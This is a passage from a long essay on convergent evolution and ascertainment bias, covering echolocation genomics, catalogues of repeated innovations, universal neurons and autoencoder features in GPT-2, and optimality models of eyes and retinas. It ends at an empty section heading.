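The hearing excess in Liu and colleagues' data rests on about a hundred changes, and the two most enriched categories concerned sperm production, which has no obvious connection to sonar. *Evolutionary Basis of High-Frequency Hearing in the Cochleae of Echolocators Revealed by Comparative Genomics* reports nearly the opposite pattern, with echolocators always showing a stronger signal than equally distant controls but no hearing category enriched.

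### Present methods

Allard and Kumar review many newer methods, most of which are meant to remove the background of chance matches. One approach counts only changes at positions that hardly vary in other mammals, since a change there is more likely to matter. This improves the signal but can discard about 90% of positions. A study that used this approach on echolocators found strong enrichment for fast-twitch muscle genes and none for hearing genes.

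Another approach compares each echolocator with a relative that does not echolocate, which removes whatever the two share by ancestry. *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis of convergent traits* (2025) pairs a microbat with a megabat and a dolphin with a sheep. A program looks for the amino acids that best separate the echolocator from its partner in both pairs, with a penalty for using too many genes or positions. Prestin and several other proteins already linked to hearing ranked among the highest of 14,509, and Allard and Kumar report strong enrichment for hearing. With only two pairs, though, many positions will separate the echolocators from their partners perfectly by chance, so the ranking is more informative than any single gene on it.

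A third method, ACEP, can detect proteins that have become alike without sharing the same substitutions. It uses a protein language model, a neural network trained on millions of protein sequences, to convert each protein into a list of numbers. It then tests whether the lists for two lineages are more similar than they would be in simulations of evolution without selection. ACEP detected prestin. Genes for sensory perception were enriched among its results for bats and toothed whales, but not in a control comparison of bats with cattle and their relatives. Genes for hearing in particular were not enriched.

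Nobody yet knows which of these methods is the most accurate, because finding out would require a complex trait whose genetic basis is fully known. Allard and Kumar also suspect that publication bias makes convergent traits seem to share a genetic basis more often than they do.

### One origin in bats, or two

All of these comparisons assume a disputed history of echolocation in bats. Bats form two suborders. All species in Yangochiroptera echolocate. Yinpterochiroptera includes horseshoe bats, which echolocate, and Old World fruit bats, which lack this kind of sonar. Either echolocation arose separately in each suborder, or the ancestor of all bats had it and the fruit bats lost it.

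Prestin has served as evidence that echolocation evolved twice in bats. The prestin tree groups the echolocating bats of both suborders together and leaves out the fruit bats, and Teeling, in *Hear, hear*, took this as support for convergence within bats. Selection on prestin might also have relaxed in fruit bats if they had lost echolocation, but there is no sign that it did. Neither argument is decisive. Fruit bats still need to hear, so selection would preserve their prestin anyway. And if their ancestors did echolocate, some of the amino acids in their prestin may have changed back, which would also make the tree group the echolocating bats together.

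Bats and toothed whales provide three independent cases of echolocation if it evolved twice in bats, but only two if it evolved once in bats. Chance alone would produce far fewer matches among three lineages than between two. Suppose each lineage has a 1% chance of acquiring one particular amino acid at each of the 805,053 positions that Parker and colleagues examined. Two lineages would then share it at about 80 positions, and three at fewer than one.

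What counts as convergence also depends on how many times bats evolved sonar. If they evolved it once, the 824 genes that favoured uniting the echolocating bats cannot reflect separate origins of it. Fruit bats would also be a doubtful control, because they may have inherited some of the changes that helped their ancestors echolocate, and comparing them with microbats would then hide those changes. *Detecting Convergence of Amino Acid Physicochemical Properties Underlying the Organismal Adaptive Convergent Evolution* (2025) handles this uncertainty by testing a different branch of the bat tree for each hypothesis. That seems the right approach until fossils or anatomy settle how many times sonar evolved.

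### The ear that bats and whales inherited

Allard and Kumar suggest why selection for sonar, if it did cause the matches in prestin, would have changed the same amino acids in bats and whales. A protein can lose its function in many ways, but very few changes may improve one that already works near its limit. They offer this as a hypothesis, with prestin as an example. If they are right, prestin would be a small-scale case of structural necessity.

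The necessity would hold only for animals with a mammalian ear. Prestin belongs to a family of proteins that carry charged particles across membranes. *Lizard and Frog Prestin* describes how it became a motor and a weaker transporter in mammals, at about the time outer hair cells took their specialised form. A stretch of 11 amino acids that hardly varies among mammals seems to have been important. Inserting it into chicken or zebrafish prestin gives that protein some motor function. Bats and whales therefore both started with outer hair cells already driven by prestin. In Powell and Mariscal's terms, the changes to prestin in the two groups look like Gouldian repetition, with selection acting twice on the same inherited part.

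Selection on prestin is not unique to echolocators either. *Molecular evolution of toothed whale genes reveals adaptations to echolocating in different environments* (2024) notes earlier evidence of such selection in the ancestors of all mammals and of all four-limbed animals. It also found some of the substitutions known from bats and dolphins, but on different branches of the whale tree than previously reported.

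A stronger test of whether echolocation requires prestin-driven outer hair cells would use an animal with a different kind of ear. Oilbirds and some swiftlets navigate dark caves by echolocating with clicks that people can hear, and birds have no outer hair cells, so echolocation in general does not require them. Sonar at the very high frequencies that bats and dolphins use might still require them, but only mammals are known to have it, so the same test isn't available.

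## Counting the cases where the structure did not evolve

Most animals that are active in the dark do not echolocate. Owls listen for the sounds their prey makes, and kiwis find theirs by smell. To estimate how likely life in the dark is to lead to echolocation, a biologist would have to count both the lineages that became active in the dark and those among them that evolved echolocation.

If n lineages faced a task and k of them evolved a structure, the simplest estimate of the probability that a lineage facing the task will evolve the structure is k/n. A list of convergent cases has ascertainment bias because it includes only the lineages that evolved the structure. It gives k but not n, so five cases could come from five lineages or from five thousand.

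### How Conway Morris and McGhee compiled their lists

The best-known catalogues are Conway Morris's *Life's Solution* (2003) and McGhee's *Convergent Evolution*. Both men collected reports of similar traits in separate lineages from across the biological literature. According to *On the Limits of Diversity*, Klimentidis's 2012 review of McGhee's book, McGhee gives a table for each trait, listing the lineages that have converged on it. Tree-like growth, for example, evolved in nine lineages of plants, and eyespots 11 times in algae.

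These tables list only lineages that evolved the trait, so they give readers no reason to ask how to count the others. Mosses and their relatives have lived on land for more than 400 million years and compete for light like other plants, but none has evolved a woody stem. They may count as failures, or growing tall may never have been a realistic option for plants built as they are.

### Vermeij's survey of innovations

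In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij asked whether innovations that seem to have evolved only once really did. He compared 23 supposedly unique innovations with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, the first group included the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language. The second group included multicellularity, eyes, ears and the injection of venom.

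Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recent account of the survey in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, where they question the idea that human evolution depended on several very improbable events. They report that the supposedly unique innovations were significantly more likely than the repeated ones to date from before the Cambrian, more than 540 million years ago. Vermeij argued that age itself makes an innovation look unique, because evidence of its other origins has had longer to disappear.

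He checked how easily that could happen by looking at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently. One such innovation was the labral tooth, a shell projection that some marine snails use to attack prey. Of the groups with a fossil record, 50 to 75% contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can die out without leaving a trace. DNA may not help either, because if an innovation arose twice in close relatives, later mutations can eventually overwrite the genetic differences between the two lineages.

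A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose ten lineages evolved something a billion years ago, and each had a 10% chance of leaving evidence we would recognise today. We would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of them and a 39% chance of finding exactly one. So if we know of the innovation at all, there is about a 60% chance that it looks unique. An innovation with a single origin would always look unique, so apparent uniqueness still favours a single origin, but by less than two to one.

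Mills and colleagues give a living example. Plants and algae photosynthesise in plastids, which descend from a bacterium that one of their ancestors took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but *Paulinella*, an amoeba, acquired similar structures from a different bacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out before the Cambrian, we would almost certainly not know that plastids had evolved twice.

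Vermeij's other explanation for uniqueness was competition. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* explains that early organisms readily swapped genes, so once most of them used one genetic code, a rival code could not have spread. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* makes a similar argument about the ability to live on light, which bacteria evolved twice, once using chlorophyll and once using another pigment, retinal. One system makes better use of the available light and the other makes better use of protein, so together they may prevent a third from evolving. If so, the rarity of these systems is poor evidence that they are hard to evolve, because the existing ones kept later lineages from evolving their own.

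Vermeij concluded that evolution at this scale is "perhaps more predictable than people want to imagine". His argument from lost evidence is sound, but it only removes a reason for thinking that the 23 innovations were improbable. It doesn't show that other lineages evolved them, and the lost lineages could include many that faced the same task and did something else. The argument also doesn't suit every item on the list. Both press accounts name human language as the one unique innovation that isn't ancient, but feathers and turtle shells are also far younger than half a billion years, and turtle shells fossilise well.

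Erwin (2015), in *Was the Ediacaran–Cambrian radiation a unique evolutionary event?*, objects that Vermeij and Gould were answering different questions. Gould thought nobody could have predicted which early animal groups would last. Vermeij argued that something like the burst of animal evolution around the start of the Cambrian was bound to happen. Erwin adds that conditions at the time were exceptional. The burst followed ice ages in which glaciers may have reached the equator, and ocean chemistry was changing, in some ways permanently. However good the fossil record, an innovation that needed those conditions could be unique because no later lineage had the same opportunity.

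Vermeij also concluded that adaptation does not depend on a lineage's evolutionary past. In *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Ord and Summers found otherwise in 103 published reports of repeated evolution in animals. If ancestry made no difference, most reports should involve distant relatives, because a large family tree contains more distant pairs of species than close ones. Instead, reports were rarer for more distantly related species. For mammals whose common ancestor lived within the past 10 million years, repeated changes in anatomy were almost 80 times as common as expected.

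That result has its own ascertainment problem. Ord and Summers found most of the reports by searching a database for terms such as "parallel evolution", which mainly turns up cases where it occurred. Biologists also tend to study groups of close relatives. Ord and Summers reply that this bias should affect all traits alike, whereas the decline with distance was much weaker for behaviour and physiology than for anatomy. That answer is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who study anatomy may compare closer relatives.

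In Vermeij's survey, 55 of 78 innovations, or 71%, evolved more than once. This figure can't be read as a probability, because the 78 are innovations that biologists had noticed and thought important, and the survey did not count the lineages that could have evolved each one.

A later study by Vermeij and Tracy Thomson has clearer boundaries because it covers only molluscs. According to UC Davis, they identified 96 unique traits, including the coiled shell and the radula, a set of tiny teeth used in feeding. The first 46 appeared over 96 million years, or about one every 2 million years, and the other 50 took 444 million years, or about one every 9 million. Vermeij believes mollusc evolution has become more predictable. But the loss of evidence for early repetition, which he argued for in 2006, could also contribute to this pattern.

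### Islands without woodpeckers

Woodpeckers never reached several islands where grubs live in the wood of trees. On some of them, other animals took up the work.

| Place | Animal | How it gets the grubs |
|---|---|---|
| Madagascar | Aye-aye | Gnaws a hole and reaches in with a thin middle finger |
| New Guinea | Striped possum | Tears the wood with its teeth and reaches in with a long fourth finger |
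| Hawaii | ʻAkiapōlāʻau, a songbird | Hammers with its short lower bill and probes with its long upper bill |
| Galápagos | Woodpecker finch | Pries them out with a twig or cactus spine |
| New Zealand | Huia, a bird now extinct | Males chiselled with a stout bill, females probed with a long curved one |

All five animals extract grubs from wood, so they all count as successes for the claim that some animal will take up the role. None has a woodpecker's long, bristly tongue, so all five count as failures for the claim that the role requires one. The ʻakiapōlāʻau hammers much as a woodpecker does, so it would count as a success for a claim about hammering. The aye-aye and the possum have also converged with each other, which a list of woodpecker-like birds would omit.

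This sample is biased too, because naturalists single out these animals for being odd. Textbooks leave out the islands where nothing filled the role, or where ordinary birds picked grubs off rotten logs.

*Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution* (Vermeij, 2015) gives a more systematic list of 32 traits that would make functional sense but have never, or hardly ever, evolved in particular groups or habitats. No turtle or bird gives birth to live young. Marine organisms have built rigid reefs since before the Cambrian, but freshwater ones have not, even though sponges and cemented bivalves live in fresh water and some lakes and rivers have enough dissolved minerals for thick shells. Many sea creatures bore into rock, shell or wood, but Vermeij knew of only one freshwater animal that does, a worm from southeast Asia.

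A lineage belongs in n only if the structure would have helped it, so some of these absences are not failures. For example, almost no aquatic plants use animals to carry their pollen underwater, but Vermeij suggests that the water may already disperse it well enough.

### What three out of three can exclude

Even a complete count leaves the probability very uncertain if n is small. Let f be the chance that a lineage facing the task fails to evolve the structure. If the lineages are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − f)ⁿ. With three lineages and a failure rate of 63%, this is 0.37³, or about 5%. Three successes in three trials therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 63%. For any unbroken run of successes, the limit is

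f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes | Lineages that faced the task | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Above 63% |
| 5 | 5 | Above 45% |
| 10 | 10 | Above 26% |
| 59 | 59 | Above 5% |
| 5 | 50 | Below 80% |

These figures are limits, so three successes out of three show only that a failure rate as high as 63% is still possible. The two rows with five successes would look identical in a catalogue, but five successes among five lineages mean that the structure probably evolves more often than not, while five among 50 mean that it usually doesn't evolve.

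The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, so three lineages with the same inherited machinery may count for little more than one. The same applies to failures that share a cause, such as a competitor that already occupies the niche.

Testing whether a task requires a particular structure takes less counting, because a single lineage that does the task equally well with a different structure, within the same limits, refutes the claim. Finding more lineages that evolved the structure cannot prove it.

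### "Universal" features in neural networks

A list of features that several neural networks share leaves out the features that did not recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, avoided this problem by testing every neuron (a single unit of the network). They compared five versions of GPT-2, a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The versions had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They chose these conditions because they should make matches as common as possible.

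They recorded each neuron's activity over 100 million tokens. For every neuron in one version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. The best of many thousands of correlations can be high by chance, so they also found the best correlation with random mixtures of the other version's neurons, and subtracted it:

excess correlation = average over the other four versions of (best real correlation − best correlation with random mixtures)

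A neuron counted as universal if this exceeded 0.5. In medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. In the small model, 4.2% passed. Many of the universal neurons have clear roles, such as responding to a particular letter, to the token after a comma or to medical text. Someone who saw only those examples would greatly overestimate how similar the networks' individual neurons are.

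The share of neurons that count as universal depends on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is the right one in principle. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied three thresholds to the small model late in its training. They found that 11.3% of neurons were universal at 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. The universal neurons are few, but they seem to matter more than the others, because silencing them changed the model's predictions much more.

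Single neurons may be the wrong units to compare, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a small number of active features. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity. Two features match if the cosine of the angle between them is high enough. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

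Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a good example of unbiased counting in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on activity from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. For every feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They divided that count by 95 to estimate the feature's chance of reappearing, so the autoencoders without a match were included in the estimate.

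On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another autoencoder. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, but 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the untrained model's features could still sound plausible, so a feature that is easy to describe may not recur.

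The experiment applied all 96 autoencoders to the same network, so it tests the method rather than whether different networks converge. A comparison between networks would have to allow for mismatches that could come from the autoencoders alone. Whether features match also depends on the level of description. The unstable features seldom matched one by one, but together they covered much the same region of activity space each time.

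Some features also fail to reappear when the size of the autoencoder changes. In experiments with activity from a Gemini model, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that between 39% and 73% of features persisted in larger autoencoders, so between 27% and 61% did not. The share depended on the original autoencoder's size and on how many features could be active at once.

Some matching methods give every feature a partner, however poor the match, and this hides the failures. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that two ways of pairing features can largely agree even when few of the pairs are closely aligned. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a stricter test that judges matches by the effects of removing features. Pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or less almost never passed.

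Even after a careful count, the choice of examples can reintroduce the bias. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single autoencoder with 32,768 features that works for several language models. The paper's example features come from a group chosen for high overlap between models, and the paper clearly warns that they are not a random sample. Without that warning, readers could easily assume they are typical.

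### A catalogue of AI design ideas

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, looks for convergence among people who design networks and lists 14 ideas that were each invented three to five times by different research groups. The ideas include attention, which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of its input, and gating, which controls how much information passes through. Spiro takes the repetition as a sign that similar problems have a limited number of workable solutions.

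But Spiro included only ideas with at least three independent inventions, and this rule can produce a list of convergent ideas by luck alone. Spiro's estimate is about 20 major research groups. If each group had a 5% chance of inventing any particular idea, the average idea would have one inventor, but about 14 out of 185 such ideas would have three or more, and nearly all of those would have between three and five.

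Luck alone doesn't fully explain the real list. At least five of Spiro's ideas were invented five times each, while the calculation predicts fewer than one such idea. Some ideas therefore seem easier to reach than others, unless the groups borrowed from each other. Spiro accepts that they may have, since researchers read each other's work, and treats the counts as upper bounds. Under a stricter rule that required different fields of application and no shared authors, attention and gating still had four origins each.

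Spiro also compiled a list of 125 named designs and their main components, which could help supply the missing n. For a given task, one could count how many designs use attention and how many do the task without it.

### Building an unbiased sample

An unbiased count starts from the task. The researcher defines the task and the structure, then lists every lineage that faced the task, or a random sample of them, before checking which ones have the structure. For the grub-hunters, this might mean every forested island above a certain size that woodpeckers never reached. Each lineage then has one of four outcomes:

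- It evolved the structure.
- It does the task in another way. This counts against the structure being likely, and also against its being necessary if the other way works as well.
- It does not do the task. This counts only against the structure being likely.
- The evidence is too poor to tell.

Leaving out the unclear cases can bias the result, because the evidence is usually worse for older lineages. It is safer to calculate the success rate twice, counting the unclear cases first as failures and then as successes. With five successes, 15 failures and ten unclear cases, the rate lies between 17% and 50%.

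The count should be of separate evolutionary opportunities, not species. A hundred species that inherited the same alternative from one ancestor count as one failure, just as they would count as one success if they had inherited the structure. If a structure takes 20 million years to evolve on average, and is equally likely to appear at any moment, a lineage that has faced the task for only 2 million years has about a 10% chance of having it, so its lack of the structure barely counts as a failure. The record should also note whether a competitor had already filled the role.

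Neural network researchers can avoid many of these difficulties. They can fix the number of training runs in advance and keep every run, including any that fail to learn the task or learn it in an unusual way. They can report matches as a share of all the neurons or features they tested, and pick examples at random from the whole set.

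## Predicting the structure from physical limits

Physics can sometimes explain why a structure evolved, which even a complete count of successes and failures can't do. If a biologist can calculate the shape of an eye from the properties of light, and real eyes match the calculation, the match is a reason to think the task shaped them, even if only a few lineages have such eyes.

Biologists call such calculations optimality models. They need a goal (such as the sharpest image), a set of possible designs, and the limits that apply to every design (such as the size of the head). The biologist works out which design best achieves the goal, then compares it with real animals.

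A match is much stronger evidence if the measurements were not used in the calculation. Suppose a wrong formula has a one in ten chance of landing close to the true value. A biologist who fixes one wrong formula in advance will seldom get a match by luck, but one who already knows the true value and tries seven wrong formulas has a 52% chance that at least one will fit. Old measurements can still provide a fair test if nobody used them to choose the formula or the numbers that go into it.

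### The facets of a compound eye

An insect's compound eye is a dome of tiny lenses, or facets. In most day-active insects, each facet contributes one dot to the image. Narrower facets allow more dots but blur each one, because light is a wave and spreads out after passing through a small opening.

If facets of width D cover a dome of radius R, neighbouring facets point in directions D/R radians apart (a radian is about 57°). Light of wavelength λ spreads over an angle of about λ/D. If the facets are so narrow that the blur is wider than the spacing, the extra dots add no detail. If they are so wide that the spacing exceeds the blur, the eye has too few dots to use the sharpness of its lenses. A simple compromise makes the two angles equal:

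D/R = λ/D, so D = √(λR)

For an eye with a radius of 1 mm (1,000 µm) and light with a wavelength of 0.5 µm, D is √500, or about 22 µm. Neighbouring facets then point about 1.3° apart.

Richard Feynman derived the same formula in his lectures by minimising the sum of the two angles. For a honeybee he assumed a radius of 3 mm and a wavelength of 0.4 µm, which give a facet width of 35 µm. A book he had consulted gave 30 µm, and he called the agreement "rather good". But according to *Section 36–4 The compound (insect) eye* (2024), a commentary on the lecture, in the recording he first used 0.5 µm and got about 40 µm, then explained that the wavelength could be shorter. The commentary also cites a measured radius of 1.22 mm, less than half his guess. With that radius and a wavelength of 0.5 µm, the formula gives 25 µm. Published facet widths for honeybees range from 25 to 32 µm, so almost any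 of these results could be counted as a success.

Comparing eyes of different sizes is a better test because the predicted ratio of facet widths doesn't depend on the wavelength assumed. If the formula is right, an eye with four times the radius should have facets twice as wide. The physiologist Horace Barlow tested this in 1952 on 27 species of bees, wasps and their relatives, and found that facet width rose roughly with the square root of eye size.

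More recent measurements show where the formula fails. Heras and Laughlin collected facet widths and angles for many parts of insect eyes in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*. Dividing the width by the angle gives the local radius of the eye's surface, which the formula uses to predict a width.

| Part of the eye | Angle between facets | Measured width (µm) | Predicted width (µm) |
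|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, average | 5.0° | 16.5 | 10 |
| Male housefly, edge | 3.5° | 20 | 13 |
| Honeybee worker, sharpest part | 1.6° | 25 | 21 |
| Male blowfly, sharpest part | 1.07° | 37 | 31 |
| Praying mantis, sharpest part | 0.64° | 47.5 | 46 |
| Dragonfly, sharpest part | 0.35° | 71 | 76 |
| Robber fly *Holcocephala*, sharpest part | 0.28° | 75 | 88 |

The match looks closer than it is, because the calculation of the radius uses the measured width. The fruit fly's facets are only 1.7 times as wide as predicted, but the angle between them is nearly three times the blur. Its eye could therefore be much sharper for its size. Hunters that must spot small prey have the eyes that come closest to the formula.

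The most likely reason for the mismatch is that eyes need sensitivity as well as sharpness, and wider facets collect more light. Biologists measure the balance between the two with the eye parameter, which is the facet width multiplied by the angle between facets. *Body size limits dim-light foraging activity in stingless bees* gives a value of about 0.3 µm for an eye working at the limit set by diffraction (the spreading of light). Higher values mean more sensitivity. That limit is stricter than the 0.5 µm given by the simple formula, because an eye needs at least two rows of facets to distinguish a dark stripe from a light one. Under the stricter rule, the ideal facet width for an eye with a 1 mm radius falls from 22 µm to 17 µm. Of the 12 parts of fly eyes that Heras and Laughlin examined, only the sharpest part of the robber fly's eye came near the limit. The other 11 differed from it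 by a factor of two or more.

Even the square-root rule doesn't hold everywhere. It implies that larger eyes should have smaller angles between facets, but *Bumblebee visual allometry results in locally improved resolution and globally improved sensitivity* found similar average angles in large and small bumblebees. The larger bees had wider facets and thicker retinas, so most of the extra size helped them catch more light, although they also saw more sharply in front.

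A honeybee's eye isn't a sphere either. *Spatial Vision and Visually Guided Behavior in Apidae* gives minimum angles of 0.9° vertically and 1.6° horizontally, and attributes the difference to the eye's oval shape. The formula assumes a single radius, so at best it predicts a value between the two.

### A compound eye as sharp as ours

The same reasoning can rule out a design altogether. To make the blur and the spacing both equal to a small angle δ, a compound eye needs facets of width λ/δ on a dome of radius

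R = λ/δ²

People can resolve details about a sixtieth of a degree (0.00029 radians) apart. A compound eye that sharp would need facets 1.7 mm wide on a dome with a radius of 5.9 m. Land and Chittka (2013), in *Vision*, likewise give a diameter of 12 m. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* repeats Kuno Kirschfeld's lower estimate of an eye a metre across with a million facets. Kirschfeld's eye, though still far too large for a human head, is smaller because he required full sharpness only in the centre of the view, as in human eyes.

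All the detectors in a camera eye share one lens, so making the image twice as sharp requires an eye about twice as large. A compound eye would have to be four times as large, so an animal of our size with sight as sharp as ours cannot have a compound eye of this kind. This limit comes close to forcing a structure, but it rules out only one alternative to the camera eye.

### Spherical lenses in water

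The cornea, at the front of the eye, does most of the focusing in air but almost none under water, because it bends light about as much as water does. A fish therefore has to focus with its lens alone, and a sphere is the lens shape that bends light most strongly.

The ability of a material to bend light depends on its refractive index. If a uniform sphere of radius R has an index n times that of the fluid around it, its focal length f, measured from its centre, is given by

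f/R = n / (2(n − 1))

Fish lenses focus at about 2.5 times their radius. According to *The Optics of the Spherical Fish Lens* (Jagger, 1992), a uniform lens would need a refractive index of 1.67 to do this, but reported values for the centre of fish lenses are only about 1.51 to 1.57. A uniform lens with an index of 1.52 would focus at about 4.1 times its radius, so the eye would have to be longer and the image would be dimmer. Spherical aberration would also blur the image, because rays that enter near the edge of a uniform sphere focus closer to the lens than rays through the middle.

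A lens that is densest at its centre reduces both problems. Its refractive index falls gradually from about 1.52 at the centre to 1.38 at the edge, so light bends throughout the lens, not only at its surface. This shortens the focal length and, if the index falls in the right way, brings the rays to nearly the same focus.

Physics Today's *How squid build their graded index spherical lenses* credits James Clerk Maxwell with showing in 1854 that such a lens could be free of aberration. It is tempting to treat this as a prediction that fish and squid later confirmed. But Posner (2026), in *Contributions of aquatic organisms to understanding the vertebrate ocular lens*, describes earlier work by David Brewster, who had already found the gradient in the lenses of haddock, sheep and oxen and suggested that it prevents aberration. Maxwell's formula also describes a lens of infinite size, with the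 object and its image both inside it:

n(r) = n₀a² / (a² + r²)

Here r is the distance from the centre, n₀ is the index there and a is a constant. Maxwell only conjectured that a finite sphere of this kind would work well in water. Jagger traced rays through a model fish lens and found that Maxwell's gradient and two other well-known gradients all gave poor images. Jagger then adjusted the gradient until the model lens focused well. Using 93% of its radius, the adjusted lens was sharp enough to match the eyesight of the tuna, the best reported for any fish. Physics therefore gives a good reason for the lens to have a gradient, but Maxwell did not predict the right one.

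In 1882 the German scientist Ludwig Matthiessen measured the lenses of ten fish species and found that the focal length averaged 2.55 times the radius. Biologists call this Matthiessen's ratio. Jagger gives a range of 2.19 to 2.82 across all reported measurements, although the ratio is sometimes treated as a constant. The ratio also depends on how dense the lens is. Jagger's models, which all had the same refractive index at the centre and the same index at the edge, gave ratios between 2.38 and 2.68, depending on the gradient. Deriving 2.55 requires knowing how much protein a lens can hold while staying clear, in addition to the optics.

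Although squid and fish lenses evolved separately, both can focus without spherical aberration, as *A Genetic Perspective on Eye Evolution* points out. Whales also returned to spherical lenses after their ancestors lived on land. The squid's lens is somewhat flatter than a fish's, according to Posner, so the match isn't exact. Still, separate origins and a physical reason for the shared feature make the graded lens much better evidence than the resemblance alone would be.

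### Nilsson and Pelger's path to an eye

Showing that a structure is optimal doesn't show that evolution can reach it. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger tested whether a camera eye could evolve through small improvements. Their model starts with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one, and every step makes the image sharper. The patch folds into a pit, and the opening of the pit narrows. A lens then forms from a slight increase in density and improves until it has a graded refractive index and a focal length that fits Matthiessen's ratio.

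They divided this path into changes of 1%, such as making part of the eye 1% longer, and needed 1,829 of them. Applied to a single length, that many changes would multiply it by 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million. To estimate the time, they assumed weak selection, little variation between individuals and a heritability of 50% (the share of the variation that offspring can inherit). Together these give a change of 0.005% per generation:

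generations = ln(80 million) / ln(1.00005) ≈ 364,000

If a generation lasts one year, the whole change takes less than half a million years.

Nilsson and Pelger chose the evolutionary path themselves and calculated how long selection would take to follow it. Popular accounts often describe this work as a computer simulation of evolution, but it contains no population and no random mutations. The assumptions were meant to be pessimistic, and some were. For example, the changes happen one after another, although several parts of a real eye could improve at once. Other assumptions were generous. The light-sensitive cells exist from the start, the necessary variation is always available, and selection favours sharper vision throughout. The calculation also leaves out the nerves that an animal needs to use a better image.

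The generation count is good evidence that eyes had enough time to evolve. It doesn't show that most lineages with a light-sensitive patch will evolve a camera eye, or how long any real lineage took. It also doesn't show that the camera eye is the only good endpoint, because Nilsson and Pelger did not compare the path to it with paths to other endpoints.

Living animals are separate evidence that the early stages are useful. In a later account, Nilsson describes flatworms with cup-shaped eyes that have no lenses, and ragworm larvae whose photoreceptors have only a pigment shield and can guide them towards or away from light. Each eye is enough for the behaviour that depends on it. This also suggests why many lineages stopped partway, since an animal that only needs to find shade gains little from a sharp image.

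### Natural contrasts and a fly's neurons

Optimality models can also predict how a nerve cell should respond. In 1981 Simon Laughlin applied one to the large monopolar cells of the blowfly, which receive signals directly from the photoreceptors. These cells respond to contrast, or how much brighter or darker a point is than average. Their range of responses is limited, so they cannot respond in a clearly different way to every contrast.

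The best use of the range depends on which contrasts the fly usually meets. If a cell has eight distinguishable levels of response and uses them equally often, each response carries three bits of information. If it gives one response half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining seven, the figure falls to 2.4 bits. To use all levels equally often, the cell's response r to a contrast c should follow the share of natural contrasts that are lower than c:

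r(c) = r_max × (share of contrasts below c)

If half of all natural contrasts fall within a narrow band, for example, half of the cell's range should be reserved for that band.

Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes such as woodland and lakeside plants, then recorded the cells' responses to changes in brightness. The two curves matched closely. Apart from the size of the largest response, he had nothing to adjust, because the scenes determined the shape of the curve. This makes his result a stricter test than Feynman's bee. (Theorists have made similar predictions about grid cells, which help mammals to track their position.)

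The model assumes that responses are equally noisy at every level and that all contrasts matter equally to the fly. It predicts only a response curve, which many arrangements of cells and ion channels could produce, so even a perfect match would not show which arrangement the fly uses.

### Oxygen and the thickness of the retina

The retina uses a great deal of oxygen, but in most vertebrates it contains no blood vessels. Oxygen has to diffuse into it from capillaries behind it, which limits how thick it can be. In a simple model with a supply on one side, the greatest thickness L is

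L = √(2KP/M)

P is the oxygen pressure at the supply, K measures how easily oxygen spreads through the tissue, and M is the rate at which the tissue uses it. Doubling the tissue's thickness requires four times the pressure, or a second supply of equal pressure on the other side. A lineage that evolves a better supply can therefore have a thicker retina, with room for more densely packed or stacked cells. If it loses that supply, its retina should become thinner.

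Damsgaard, Lauridsen and colleagues tested this across fishes and mammals in *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye*. They estimated that the ancestor of bony fishes, about 425 million years ago, had a retina 194 µm thick with no extra oxygen supply. Retinal thickness then doubled on six independent occasions, reaching more than 500 µm in some species. Many fish have a dense network of capillaries behind the retina, which works with acid-sensitive haemoglobin to greatly raise the oxygen pressure. That network evolved at least twice and disappeared 23 times. Other fish and many mammals have capillaries inside the retina instead. In mammals, a full network of capillaries inside the retina evolved at least three times and disappeared at least five times.

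The changes in thickness generally went in the predicted direction. The retina became about 30% thicker on the branch where most modern fish acquired the high-pressure system, and loaches, which lost it, have thin retinas. Eels also lost it, but they evolved capillaries inside the retina and kept more of the retina's thickness. Including losses as well as gains makes the study a stronger test. Its main weakness is that the ancestral eyes are reconstructions, so the order of events is uncertain. A better supply may have made thicker retinas possible, or thicker retinas may have created selection for a better supply.

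A thick retina physically needs an extra source of oxygen, but this limit doesn't determine which one, and eels and perch use different structures to supply it.

### Can an optimality model fail?

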